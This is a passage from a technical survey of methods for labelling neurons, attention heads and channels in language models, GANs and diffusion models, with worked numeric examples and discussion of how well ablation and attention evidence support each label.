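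PRISM measures this by turning the five descriptions into vectors and averaging their similarity, so a low value suggests a polysemantic neuron. The values correlated highly with the judgements of one of PRISM's developers, but the comparison covered only six cases and had no independent judge. The measure also depends on wording, because two descriptions of the same pattern can look different if they mention different contexts. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models for the same task and lists up to three meanings for a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

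### Describing what a neuron promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the feature that promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war", also developed two ways to describe a unit from its effect on the output.

*Vocabulary projection* uses only the model's weights. At the end of a language model, a matrix turns the final vector of a token into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a neuron's output weights v by the same matrix, after a rescaling step, shows which tokens the neuron promotes or suppresses. For example, if we ignore the rescaling, let v = (2, −1) and let the matrix have the rows (1.5, −1) for "war", (0.5, 1) for "table" and (−1, 1) for "peace". The scores are then 3 + 1 = 4 for "war", 1 − 1 = 0 for "table" and −2 − 1 = −3 for "peace". A language model writes a description of the neuron from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

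In the *token change* experiment, the researcher runs the model on 32 random pieces of text, sets the neuron to a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most. These changes include effects that pass through later layers, which vocabulary projection leaves out.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions on 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five activate it more on average. In the output test, Llama writes text while the researchers amplify the neuron, and again while they amplify each of two random neurons. A judge model then has to pick out the text that fits the description. A random description would pass the input test about half the time and the output test a third of the time.

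| Source of the description | Passed input test | Passed output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top excerpts, single attempt | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Top excerpts, Choi and colleagues | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Token change | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| First, third and fourth descriptions joined | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Descriptions from top excerpts do well on the input test but barely better than chance on the output test. Choi and colleagues' extra work improved both results by only a few points. Joining the descriptions keeps most of the advantages of each but makes the label longer.

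Even the best output result is only 12 points above chance. The descriptions may be poor, or changing one neuron may affect the text too little for a judge to recognise the concept. The small effect of changing one neuron is probably part of the reason, because the methods did better on SAE entries for the token vectors, where the best results were around 66% in Gemma 2.

The two kinds of description often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them for 100 SAE entries whose descriptions had passed both tests, and judged 41% of the pairs to be similar. In 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

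Output descriptions can also help researchers find activating inputs that a text collection doesn't contain. Some SAE entries appear to be dead because no text in the collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the promoted and suppressed tokens as clues to find inputs that activated 62% of the dead entries they tried for the token vectors, but only 9% of those for MLP blocks. An input was often just one such token after the marker that opens a text.

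Vocabulary projection works less well in early layers, whose contributions pass through many more steps before reaching the output. Neither method can easily describe a role that no token expresses, such as tracking a word's position. Negative activations also complicate descriptions. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied promotes the name when its activation is negative, so "John" should appear among the tokens its output weights suppress. The description in Choi and colleagues' database, which is based on the neuron's inputs, doesn't mention "John".

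### Agents that investigate neurons

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published the most favourable results so far for short descriptions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which they also used in their sparsity test. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, much as MAIA does for image units, instead of asking a language model to summarise a fixed set of excerpts.

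They also redefined a neuron's meanings in terms of its connections. For different texts, they traced which earlier neurons drive the neuron's activation and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the texts by these connections and counted each group, which they call a mode, as one meaning. Two texts on different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed that of the others, and the rest had only a few modes.

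The descriptions did well in three tests:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
- Replacing strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that was possible to repair.
- Text written from a description could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

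The 95% result comes from the least demanding of these tests. Random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a neuron, so a description that is much too broad could still separate the two. In the earlier example, "legal terms" would rule out a cooking recipe as reliably as "rental contracts" does. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it depends on individual tokens and on the effect on the model. The written texts show that a description names something that activates the neuron, but a neuron with a second role that the description omits could also pass that test.

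Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. Removing the weak activations did little harm, which is a better reason for concentrating on strong ones than earlier methods had. This may not hold equally well in other models, since all the figures come from one model and inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons a model needs for each token varies considerably with its size.

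Shilov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that concise descriptions can predict strong activations. To label their own groups of neurons, they gave a language model up to 100 excerpts on which a group matters, and the next-token predictions before and after removing the group. The labels draw on both the input and the group's effect on predictions, but Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

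## Describing attention heads

For each token, an attention head produces a set of attention weights and a vector, rather than a single activation. The weights determine how much the head copies from every token in the text, and the head adds the vector to the token's own. A full label would cover both which tokens the head attends to and what it adds. Of the 16 labelling studies that Feldhus and Kopf tabulate for language models, only two describe heads.

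### Where a head reads and what it writes

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, express a head as two matrices. Let hᵢ be the vector of the token that the head is processing and hⱼ the vector of a token it may read from. The query-key matrix W_QK gives each pair a score,

sᵢⱼ = hᵢ W_QK hⱼᵀ / √d,

where d is a constant that depends on the size of the head. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

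αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The value-output matrix W_VO then determines what the head writes:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ W_VO.

W_QK is the product of two smaller matrices. One turns hᵢ into a short vector called the query, the other turns hⱼ into a vector called the key, and the score is the dot product of the query and the key.

Suppose a head is processing "capital" in "French capital", and the text begins with a marker. The query for "capital" is (1, 2), and we ignore the division by √d. The last two columns show hⱼW_VO and the same vector multiplied by the attention weight.

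| Token read | Key | Score | Weight | Vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.705 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| French | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.260 | (4, 0) | (1.04, 0) |
| capital | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.035 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.04) |

The head writes the sum of the contributions, (1.11, 0.04). If the first entry raises the score of "Paris" as the next word, the head promotes "Paris" almost entirely because of "French". But the attention weights alone would suggest that the head mainly reads the opening marker.

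### Reading the attention pattern

The oldest way to label a head is to look at its attention weights. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google that reads a whole passage at once. For every word, they took the other word with the highest weight as the head's prediction, and compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of newspaper text. Their baseline was the best rule of the form "always choose the word n places away".

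| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner, such as "the", to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb particle, such as "up", to its verb | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for particles has the highest accuracy, but choosing the previous word does nearly as well. The heads for objects and determiners are much better evidence of a grammatical role. They beat their baselines by more than 40 points, and picking the best of 144 heads is very unlikely to produce gaps that large by luck. Another head correctly linked mentions of the same person or thing 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based program.

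In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) set criteria for labelling attention heads in translation models. They called a head positional if its highest attention weight fell on the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. They called a head syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than a fixed-distance rule. They also found a head in the first layer that tends to point to the rarest word in the sentence. In a model trained on film subtitles, it did so in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably rare word.

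"Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention" (2019) tested which heads a translation model needs by multiplying each head's output by an adjustable gate and continuing training with a penalty on the number of open gates. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 heads that process the English sentence lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points. Heads with positional or syntactic labels generally survived longest, which suggests that the labeled heads are important. The removed heads may also have been useful before pruning, because the remaining heads kept training and could have taken over their work.

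### The dispute over attention as explanation

A clear attention pattern can still be misleading about what a head contributes. In BERT's sixth to tenth layers, more than half of the attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to this token when their usual function doesn't apply. For example, in the head that links objects to verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator.

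In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) confirmed that these large weights carry little information. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, as in the last column of the "French capital" table. By this measure, the separator contributed little, because the tokens with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors. Very common words also had short vectors, although their attention weights were not systematically smaller. Anyone who labels a head from its pattern should therefore also look at the weighted vectors.

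Jain and Wallace (2019) raised a broader objection in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, with a single attention layer near the output. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction. Neither held reliably. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it was about 0.3. One network seemed to classify a review as negative because it attended to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other attention weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction.

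Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, and had cut them off from the parameters that normally compute them. They also argued that finding other weights that give a similar prediction doesn't make the original ones wrong, since a prediction can have several adequate explanations. For some tasks, attention hardly matters. Replacing the attention weights with equal ones lowered the score for classifying news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960.

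Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To compare how useful the weights were, they gave them to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently identify words that matter for the task, although on one medical dataset the alternative weights worked just as well.

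Neither side tested transformers, but part of the problem probably applies to them too. In a recurrent network, the vector for "was" also contains information about the words around it, so a network that attends to "was" may be using information from a nearby word such as "waste". Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with other measures of importance in models that don't mix information between words. Transformers mix it at every layer, so in later layers an attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from but not which words the information came from.

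The dispute is about why a network made a particular prediction, whereas a label such as "links objects to verbs" describes a pattern across many sentences. Clark and colleagues' accuracies support that description, but they don't show what the head does with the verb it finds.

### Reading the weights as a table of tokens

Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, labels what a head writes without running the model on any text. Let E be the matrix that gives each token its starting vector, and U the output matrix used in vocabulary projection. Then

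M = E W_VO U

is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "France" and column "Paris" indicates how strongly the head promotes "Paris" when it reads "France".

With 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so the researcher looks only at the rows relevant to a chosen relation. For "country to capital", they list pairs such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo, and compute the share of pairs in which the capital is among the k highest entries in the country's row. If this holds for 12 of 40 countries, the score is 0.30. Elhelo and Geva usually set k to 10 and count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 0.15. This threshold is far above chance, since a random token would be among the top 10 of 50,000 only 0.02% of the time. But a head can still get the label "country to capital" if it fails to promote the capital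 for 85% of countries.

They tested 20 relations in six language models. To check the scores against behaviour, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads' scores for "country to capital" correlated at 0.85 with how often those heads promoted the right capital.

They also removed the heads with the highest scores by setting their outputs to zero, up to 150 at once in most models and up to 250 in Llama 3.1 70B. In the language model Pythia 12B, this lowered accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to 0%, while accuracy was 95% after removing the same number of random heads. Accuracy on other relations stayed at about 90%. For some relations, removing the heads affected other tasks more. Removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives, such as "big" into "bigger", lowered accuracy on other tasks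 from 92% to 63%.

These results are good evidence for the output claim about a group of heads, but weaker evidence about any single head. Many heads implement the same relation to different degrees. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that removing one head may change little if another does the same work. The same is true of the neurons for words after "an".

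MAPS can also propose a label when the researcher has no relation in mind. It finds the 30 tokens whose vectors lengthen most when multiplied by W_VO, lists the five tokens that the head promotes most for each, and has GPT-4o describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps units of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Human judges agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases on whether there was a pattern.

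MAPS leaves out W_QK, so its label for a head doesn't show when the head reads a given token. It also can't describe functions that can't be written as pairs of tokens, such as those that depend on position. This may be why it finds fewer patterns in early layers, where the model's representations may not yet be close to its output vocabulary.

### Naming what a head writes about a picture

Image transformers have no vocabulary of output words, but CLIP provides a substitute because it gives pictures and texts comparable vectors. In 2023, Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt used these vectors to label the heads of CLIP's image network. The network's final vector for a picture is a sum of contributions from the heads and other parts, so they could compare each head's contribution directly with the vectors of texts.

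One method collects a head's contributions for many pictures and searches a long list of phrases for the one that accounts for most of the variation among them. It then subtracts the part that this phrase explains and repeats the search. If a head's contribution is close to "red" for one picture and "blue" for another, the method will produce a list of colour words, and a person can label the head "colour". This label names a property that can take different values, rather than a single concept that is either present or absent. Some heads in the later layers specialise in properties such as colour, shape, number or location, while others have no obvious theme.

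This works for heads in late layers, which write almost directly into the final vector. CLIP's neurons have little direct effect on that vector, so in a follow-up the three researchers traced each neuron's second-order effect, which is its contribution to the output through later attention heads. They approximated this effect with a single direction for each neuron and described that direction as a combination of a few texts. Many neurons received unrelated texts, so the description of what a neuron writes can be as polysemantic as the description of what activates it.

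The other head-labelling study in Feldhus and Kopf's survey, by Neo and colleagues (2024), works in the opposite direction, tracing how heads in language models activate later neurons. The study starts with a neuron that promotes a particular token, collects prompts that activate it, and identifies which heads are responsible. A language model then describes what those prompts have in common.

### Starting from a concept

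A researcher who wants to change how a model handles a known concept can search directly for the attention heads associated with that concept. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, represent the concept as a vector, for example the direction of an SAE entry that someone has labelled "French". They run the model on texts that express the concept and use cosine similarity to measure how closely each head's output points in the same direction as that vector. The heads with the highest average similarity, usually five, form the concept's module.

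In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, the five heads for "French" were all in the later layers. To test them, Su and colleagues reversed the sign of their outputs. The model then answered less than 2% of 3,188 French questions in French, down from 85%. Steering with the SAE entry itself reduced this share to 4% at best.

This is strong evidence that the five heads can control the language of the answer. It is weaker evidence of how the model normally chooses a language, because reversing a contribution pushes the model away from French, while removing it would only withdraw support. The module can also affect more than the concept it is named after. When Su and colleagues reversed the heads for "San Francisco" and asked for five cities in California, the model's list included New York and London. They suspect that the SAE entry covers several concepts, but the heads may equally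 well have other functions.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vector a head writes, which was also the problem with attention weights. If a concept has the direction (1, 0), a head that writes (0.1, 0) has a similarity of 1 and one that writes (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8, although the second adds 40 times as much of the concept. The method also returns the requested number of heads whether or not they matter, so the intervention is needed to show that they do.

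### Describing a head with rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe reading and writing together. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict when each SAE entry would be active. Their simplest rules have the form "A … B", which means an entry is active at B if A occurred earlier. For example, one entry in the first layer is active at "then" when "If" came earlier in the text.

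The method derives each entry's rule from the weights by looking for a pair, A and B, in which the query-key matrix makes B attend strongly to A and the value part of the head makes A activate the entry. A language model that reads the excerpts that activate it most might describe the same entry as "conditional sentences", but the rule also specifies which earlier word matters.

Other rules depend on the absence of a word, which is hard to see from top excerpts. An entry for web addresses is active at "com" after "://", unless the text also contains "twitter". Because attention weights sum to 1, a token with a high attention score lowers the weights of the others. Suppose "://" has a score of 2 and all other tokens together count as one token with a score of 0. The weight of "://" is then e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. If "twitter" appears with a score of 4, the weight drops to e²/(e² + 1 + e⁴) = 0.12.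 Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by inserting such competing words into texts, which lowered the activation of first-layer entries on average. They also found entries that depend on counts, including one that tends to be more active the more often "games" appears.

The simple rules described most entries well, but an entry often needed about 100 of them, too many for a short label. They did worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish an entry's 100 strongest activations from 100 cases where it was inactive. Still, a single head produced many entries with different rules, and one label for the whole head would have to leave most of them out.

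### Induction heads

The best-understood heads are *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head both attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared and raises that token's score as the next output.

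The mechanism in small models requires two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "blue lamp" and later "blue" again:

1. At "lamp", a head in an earlier layer copies in the information that the previous token was "blue".
2. At the second "blue", the induction head's query matches this information, so "lamp" gets a high attention weight.
3. The induction head's value-output matrix copies "lamp", which makes it more likely as the next token.

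In this case, the attention pattern, the weights and ablation all support the same label. The pattern shows that the head attends to the token right after the earlier match. The query-key weights compare the current token with the token before each earlier position, and the value-output weights raise the score of whichever token the head attends to. In a MAPS table, this copying would appear as high values on the diagonal.

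For the ablation test, Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which indicates how much it benefits from earlier text. In small transformers without MLP blocks, almost all of this benefit disappeared when they removed the induction heads. They also changed the architecture so that a token's key could include information from the previous token, which otherwise requires a head in an earlier layer. With this change, single-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, showed the improvement too.

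The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models and couldn't trace the mechanism through MLP blocks. Induction heads formed at about the same time as the models began to benefit more from earlier text, but something else that developed then could account for part of the improvement.

### Heads with several functions

The label "induction head" describes only part of what some heads do. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that meets the definition on random tokens but also helps to translate. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the word in an earlier version that matches the meaning of the next word, and it generally promotes the correct translation. Another head that meets the definition matches abstract patterns. In a list where "month, animal" has the label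 0 and "colour, fruit" has the label 3, it gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same category, often skipping lines that share a word but not the pattern.

A broader label, such as "finds a similar earlier passage and copies what came next", covers all three behaviours. Tests on random tokens alone would not have led to this label, because random tokens contain no translations or categories. Someone who tested the first head only on multilingual text might have called it a translation head.

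Other heads have several functions that no single broader label covers. Elhelo and Geva divided their relations into four categories: knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations on words, such as copying. Of the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B implemented relations from more than one category. They also checked heads that earlier studies had labelled and found additional functions for every one.

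The surrounding text can determine which function a head performs. In Llama 3.1 8B, MAPS scores for mapping a word to its last letter had a correlation of 0.67 with heads' outputs when the heads could attend only to that word, but 0.36 when they could also attend to the rest of the prompt. A more accurate description of such a head would list its functions and the contexts in which it performs each one. For "country to capital", the correlation was 0.85 in both conditions, so a single relation can adequately describe the outputs of some heads.

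## Finding and switching object units in image generators

A classifier takes pictures as input, so researchers can label its filters using pictures that people have already annotated. An image generator takes random numbers instead, so researchers use a segmentation model to outline and name the objects in the pictures the generator produces. A generator's units are easier to label in one respect, because their effects are visible in the output.

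In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) first looked for units whose activation maps matched an object in the generated image, then forced sets of units off and on to see whether the object disappeared or appeared. Their generators were Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms.

### Matching units to objects

The matching stage follows Network Dissection, except that the segmentation model replaces the human annotations and the threshold is different for every pair of unit and concept. For the unit's mask M and the concept's segmented region S, Bau and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest information quality ratio,

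I(M; S) / H(M, S).

The joint entropy H measures the uncertainty about whether a pixel lies in the mask and whether it lies in the object. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one of these reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio I/H is 0 if the mask and object are unrelated, and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose sofas cover 20% of all pixels. A high threshold might give a mask that covers 0.5% of pixels, all on sofas, for an information ratio of 0.015 and an IoU of 0.025. A lower threshold might give a mask that covers 20% of pixels, four fifths of them on sofas, for a ratio of 0.32 and an IoU of 0.67. Network Dissection's fixed threshold would produce the small mask, and the unit would be rejected. Choosing the threshold with the higher information ratio would produce the large mask. IoU scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

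In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Many units can match the same object. Of the 512 units in one layer of that generator, 31 matched tables or table parts, and 65 of 512 units in a living-room generator matched sofas.

Almost no units in the first layer of the living-room generator matched objects, apart from two that weakly matched the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 contained many object units, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. Most object units are in the middle of a generator, rather than near the end as in a classifier, presumably because the generator still has to turn the objects into pixels.

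### How people judged the labels

Bau and colleagues asked online workers to describe the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator, and collected five to nine descriptions per unit. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of those units a confident label, which matched the workers' word in 104 cases. Most of the other labels differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" instead of "sofa". Workers in a second survey judged 149 of the 154 labels (97%) accurate.

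This figure excludes the 311 units that people couldn't agree on and the 47 that the method couldn't label confidently. The confirmed labels cover 29% of all units in the layer.

The five rejected labels show how the choice of pictures affects a label. For example, people called one unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 pictures that activated it most, but the method found that the unit matched ceilings more often than sofas across 1,000 pictures.

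Some of the 47 units without a confident label responded to things the segmentation model had no label for. For example, people could easily see that one unit was consistently active on letterbox bars, the white stripes at the top and bottom of some pictures.

The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues used it again in 2020 and reported an average IoU of only 23.4% for objects and 54.2% for materials. It has particular trouble with distorted pictures. In bedrooms from an older generator, it labeled some areas "sky", "ground" and "building", so Bau and colleagues suggested excluding units associated with unrealistic pictures before assigning labels.

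### Switching units off and on

To test whether a set of units U produces a concept c, Bau and colleagues either ablate the units or insert them by setting them to a constant k. For each unit, k is its average activation where the concept is present. The *average causal effect* (ACE) is

ACE = E[s(xᵢ)] − E[s(xₐ)],

where xᵢ is the picture with the units inserted, xₐ is the picture with them ablated, and s is 1 where the segmentation model finds the concept and 0 elsewhere. E is the average over many pictures and locations. They divide the result by how common the concept normally is, so that rare and common objects are comparable.

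Suppose doors appear at 2% of locations normally, 5% when the units are inserted and 0.5% when they are ablated. The ACE is then (0.05 − 0.005)/0.02 = 2.25. If the units were only correlated with doors, inserting or ablating them would not affect the number of doors, and the ACE would be 0.

There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, so nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a number α between 0 and 1, which sets how far the intervention changes it. Ablation multiplies the activation r by 1 − α, and insertion replaces it with αk + (1 − α)r. If r is 8, k is 20 and α is 0.25, ablation gives 6 and insertion gives 11. They start with values of α proportional to the units' IoU scores, then adjust them by gradient descent to minimise

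−ACE + λ‖α‖.

The second term penalises large values of α, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The 20 units with the highest α form the set for that concept, and the same 20 are used in every picture.

In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the people, and ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can more easily leave out objects that are optional in a type of scene, and chairs are rarely optional in a conference room. Alternatively, 20 units may be too few for some objects, since dozens of units can match tables or sofas.

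Their 2020 experiments give some support to this second explanation. One unit in a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the generator often drew large windows without activating it, so other units can probably draw them too. In a church generator, ablating the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees removed 53.3% of tree pixels and left the buildings unchanged. The generator filled the gaps with walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

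The effect of activating units depends on the surroundings. Setting 20 door units to the same high values added doors to church buildings, and the doors' size, material and orientation suited each building. Doors appeared most readily where there was already a window, but the intervention couldn't add doors to the sky or trees.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Units of GANs*, traced the effect of this change through later layers. The effect was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, so the later layers evidently suppress doors in unsuitable places, though it remained unclear how. A more accurate label for these units would be "door, if the surroundings are suitable".

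### Units that cause visible flaws

Some units produce errors rather than objects. Bau and colleagues took about ten minutes to look at the ten pictures that most activated each of 512 units and pick out 20 units whose pictures had obvious flaws.

Ablating these artifact units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when the two sets are more alike. People preferred pictures with the artifact units ablated to the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, and pictures with random units ablated in 49.9%. The 2019 version gives different distances, 52.87 before ablating the artifact units and 32.11 after, but the same pattern.

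This is good evidence that the units contribute to the flaws. However, the size of the improvement is specific to this test, because Bau and colleagues used generated pictures that strongly activated the artifact units. An average picture would presumably have fewer flaws to remove.

They also ranked units automatically by the Fréchet distance of the pictures that most activated each one. Ten of the 20 worst units were among those a person had chosen. An automatic ranking can find some harmful units that have no object label, but it doesn't show what is wrong with their pictures.

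### Style channels in StyleGAN

StyleGAN2, a later GAN, converts its random numbers into style parameters, each of which controls the strength of one channel. Researchers can change a single parameter and see how the picture changes. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) looked for channels that affect one region, such as the hair or mouth in a portrait.

For each channel, they calculated how much each part of the picture would change if they adjusted the style parameter slightly. For each region, they took the most affected parts, as many as the region contained, and divided their overlap with the region by the square of the region's size. Dividing by the square keeps large regions from scoring highest by chance. In a grid of 1,024 squares, two random sets of m squares overlap on m²/1,024 squares on average, and dividing by m² gives 1/1,024 whatever the size. A channel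 counted as local if the same region scored highest in most of 1,000 pictures and at least twice as often as any other.

In a face generator, 1,871 of 6,048 channels were local, compared with 421 of 5,376 in a bedroom generator. Different ear channels controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and whether it had an earring. Because the method measures a channel's influence on the picture, its labels are closer to a claim about the channel's effect on the output than labels based on activation maps are. But it measures the effect of a very small change, so the researcher still has to check what a larger change does.

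Wu and colleagues also used example pictures to search for channels that control a chosen attribute. They scored each channel by dividing its average difference from its usual value by the spread of that difference across the examples. If a channel's value in grey-haired portraits differs from usual by 2.4 on average, with a spread of 0.6, its score is 4. A spread of 2.4 would lower the score to 1, because the difference is much less consistent across the portraits.

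Researchers inspected the 30 highest-scoring channels for each of 26 attributes and found at least one channel that controlled the attribute in 16 cases. Grey hair had one such channel, while fringes had several, each producing a different style. They found none for "young", "chubby" or "high cheekbones", which involve several visible properties at once. *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023) reports editing about 35 facial attributes, using 20 to 50 examples to locate the channels.

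In contrast, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021), in *Network Bending*, write that changing individual features of StyleGAN2 normally has no meaningful effect, because many of them are redundant. They group channels with similar activation maps and change each group together. The two findings are compatible. Wu and colleagues selected the most promising channels from thousands, and more than two thirds of the channels in their face generator were not local, so a channel picked at random may well have no useful label.

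### Single units in diffusion models

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps, usually following a text prompt. The same unit acts at every step, so changing it may have different effects at different steps. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) described using Network Dissection on diffusion models as unexplored.

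In three diffusion models, *Stitch* (2025) used IoU to find attention heads whose maps outline objects. At step 10 of 50, one head's map in FLUX already showed where an object would be. This supports a label for the head's attention pattern, but it doesn't show that the head determines the object's location.

The clearest experiments on single neurons concern memorised pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can reproduce some training pictures almost exactly when given their original captions. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible among those in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the image. For each caption, they switched off neurons with unusual activations until the copying stopped. They then switched neurons back on and removed from the set any that weren't needed to prevent the copying.

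For exact copies, this left a median of four neurons per caption, and only one for 28 captions. Ablating the selected neurons reduced a measure of similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while ablating random neurons reduced it only to 0.80. Some neurons affected many pictures. Two neurons, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of the captions that produced exact copies.

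Hintersdorf and colleagues suggested that these neurons trigger the copying of the pictures and that other parts of the network carry it out. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Finding DoRI* that the model could still reproduce the pictures from other inputs after pruning, and that different pruning methods selected different weights for the same picture. The ablation therefore supports a label such as "needed to copy this picture from this caption", but not "contains this picture".

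Attention heads also affect memorisation. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by how much their attention maps changed when the model had no prompt. They suppressed three heads in each of the first four cross-attention layers. Suppressing the highest-ranked heads reduced copying substantially, suppressing random heads reduced it moderately, and suppressing the lowest-ranked heads had almost no effect. The random sets probably sometimes included important heads.

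Park, Ko and colleagues scored the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion against 34 ordinary concepts, such as material and animals, in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024). At every step while the model generated 2,100 pictures, they compared each head's responses to one word per concept and gave the head a point for the concept with the strongest response. They then weakened the heads in order of their scores for a concept. In one picture, a copper object lost its copper appearance after they weakened the 11 highest-scoring heads for "material". When they started with the lowest-scoring heads, the copper appearance remained visible until they had weakened 71.

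The order clearly matters, but "weakening" a head meant multiplying its attention maps by −2. This probably has a stronger effect than removing the head, as does the sign reversal in Su and colleagues' experiments. Adjusting the heads according to their scores also reduced misreadings of ambiguous words, such as "Apple" for the electronics brand, from 63.0% to 15.9%.

Changing one head at a time can also have a recognisable effect. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) shows that perturbing certain heads in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 consistently adds a glow, changes the geometry or introduces a particular kind of lighting. Other interventions are harder to interpret. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that silencing a small fraction of one group of heads in FLUX.2 turned the whole picture into incoherent patches. These heads are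 clearly important, but the effect of removing them doesn't suggest an object or property to name them after.

Swapping activations may be more informative than removing them. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) takes pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, generates a picture from each prompt using the same noise, and swaps parts of the network's computation between the two. A judge model determines which version of the attribute appears. Broken pictures count as failures, so an intervention can't pass the test merely by damaging the picture.

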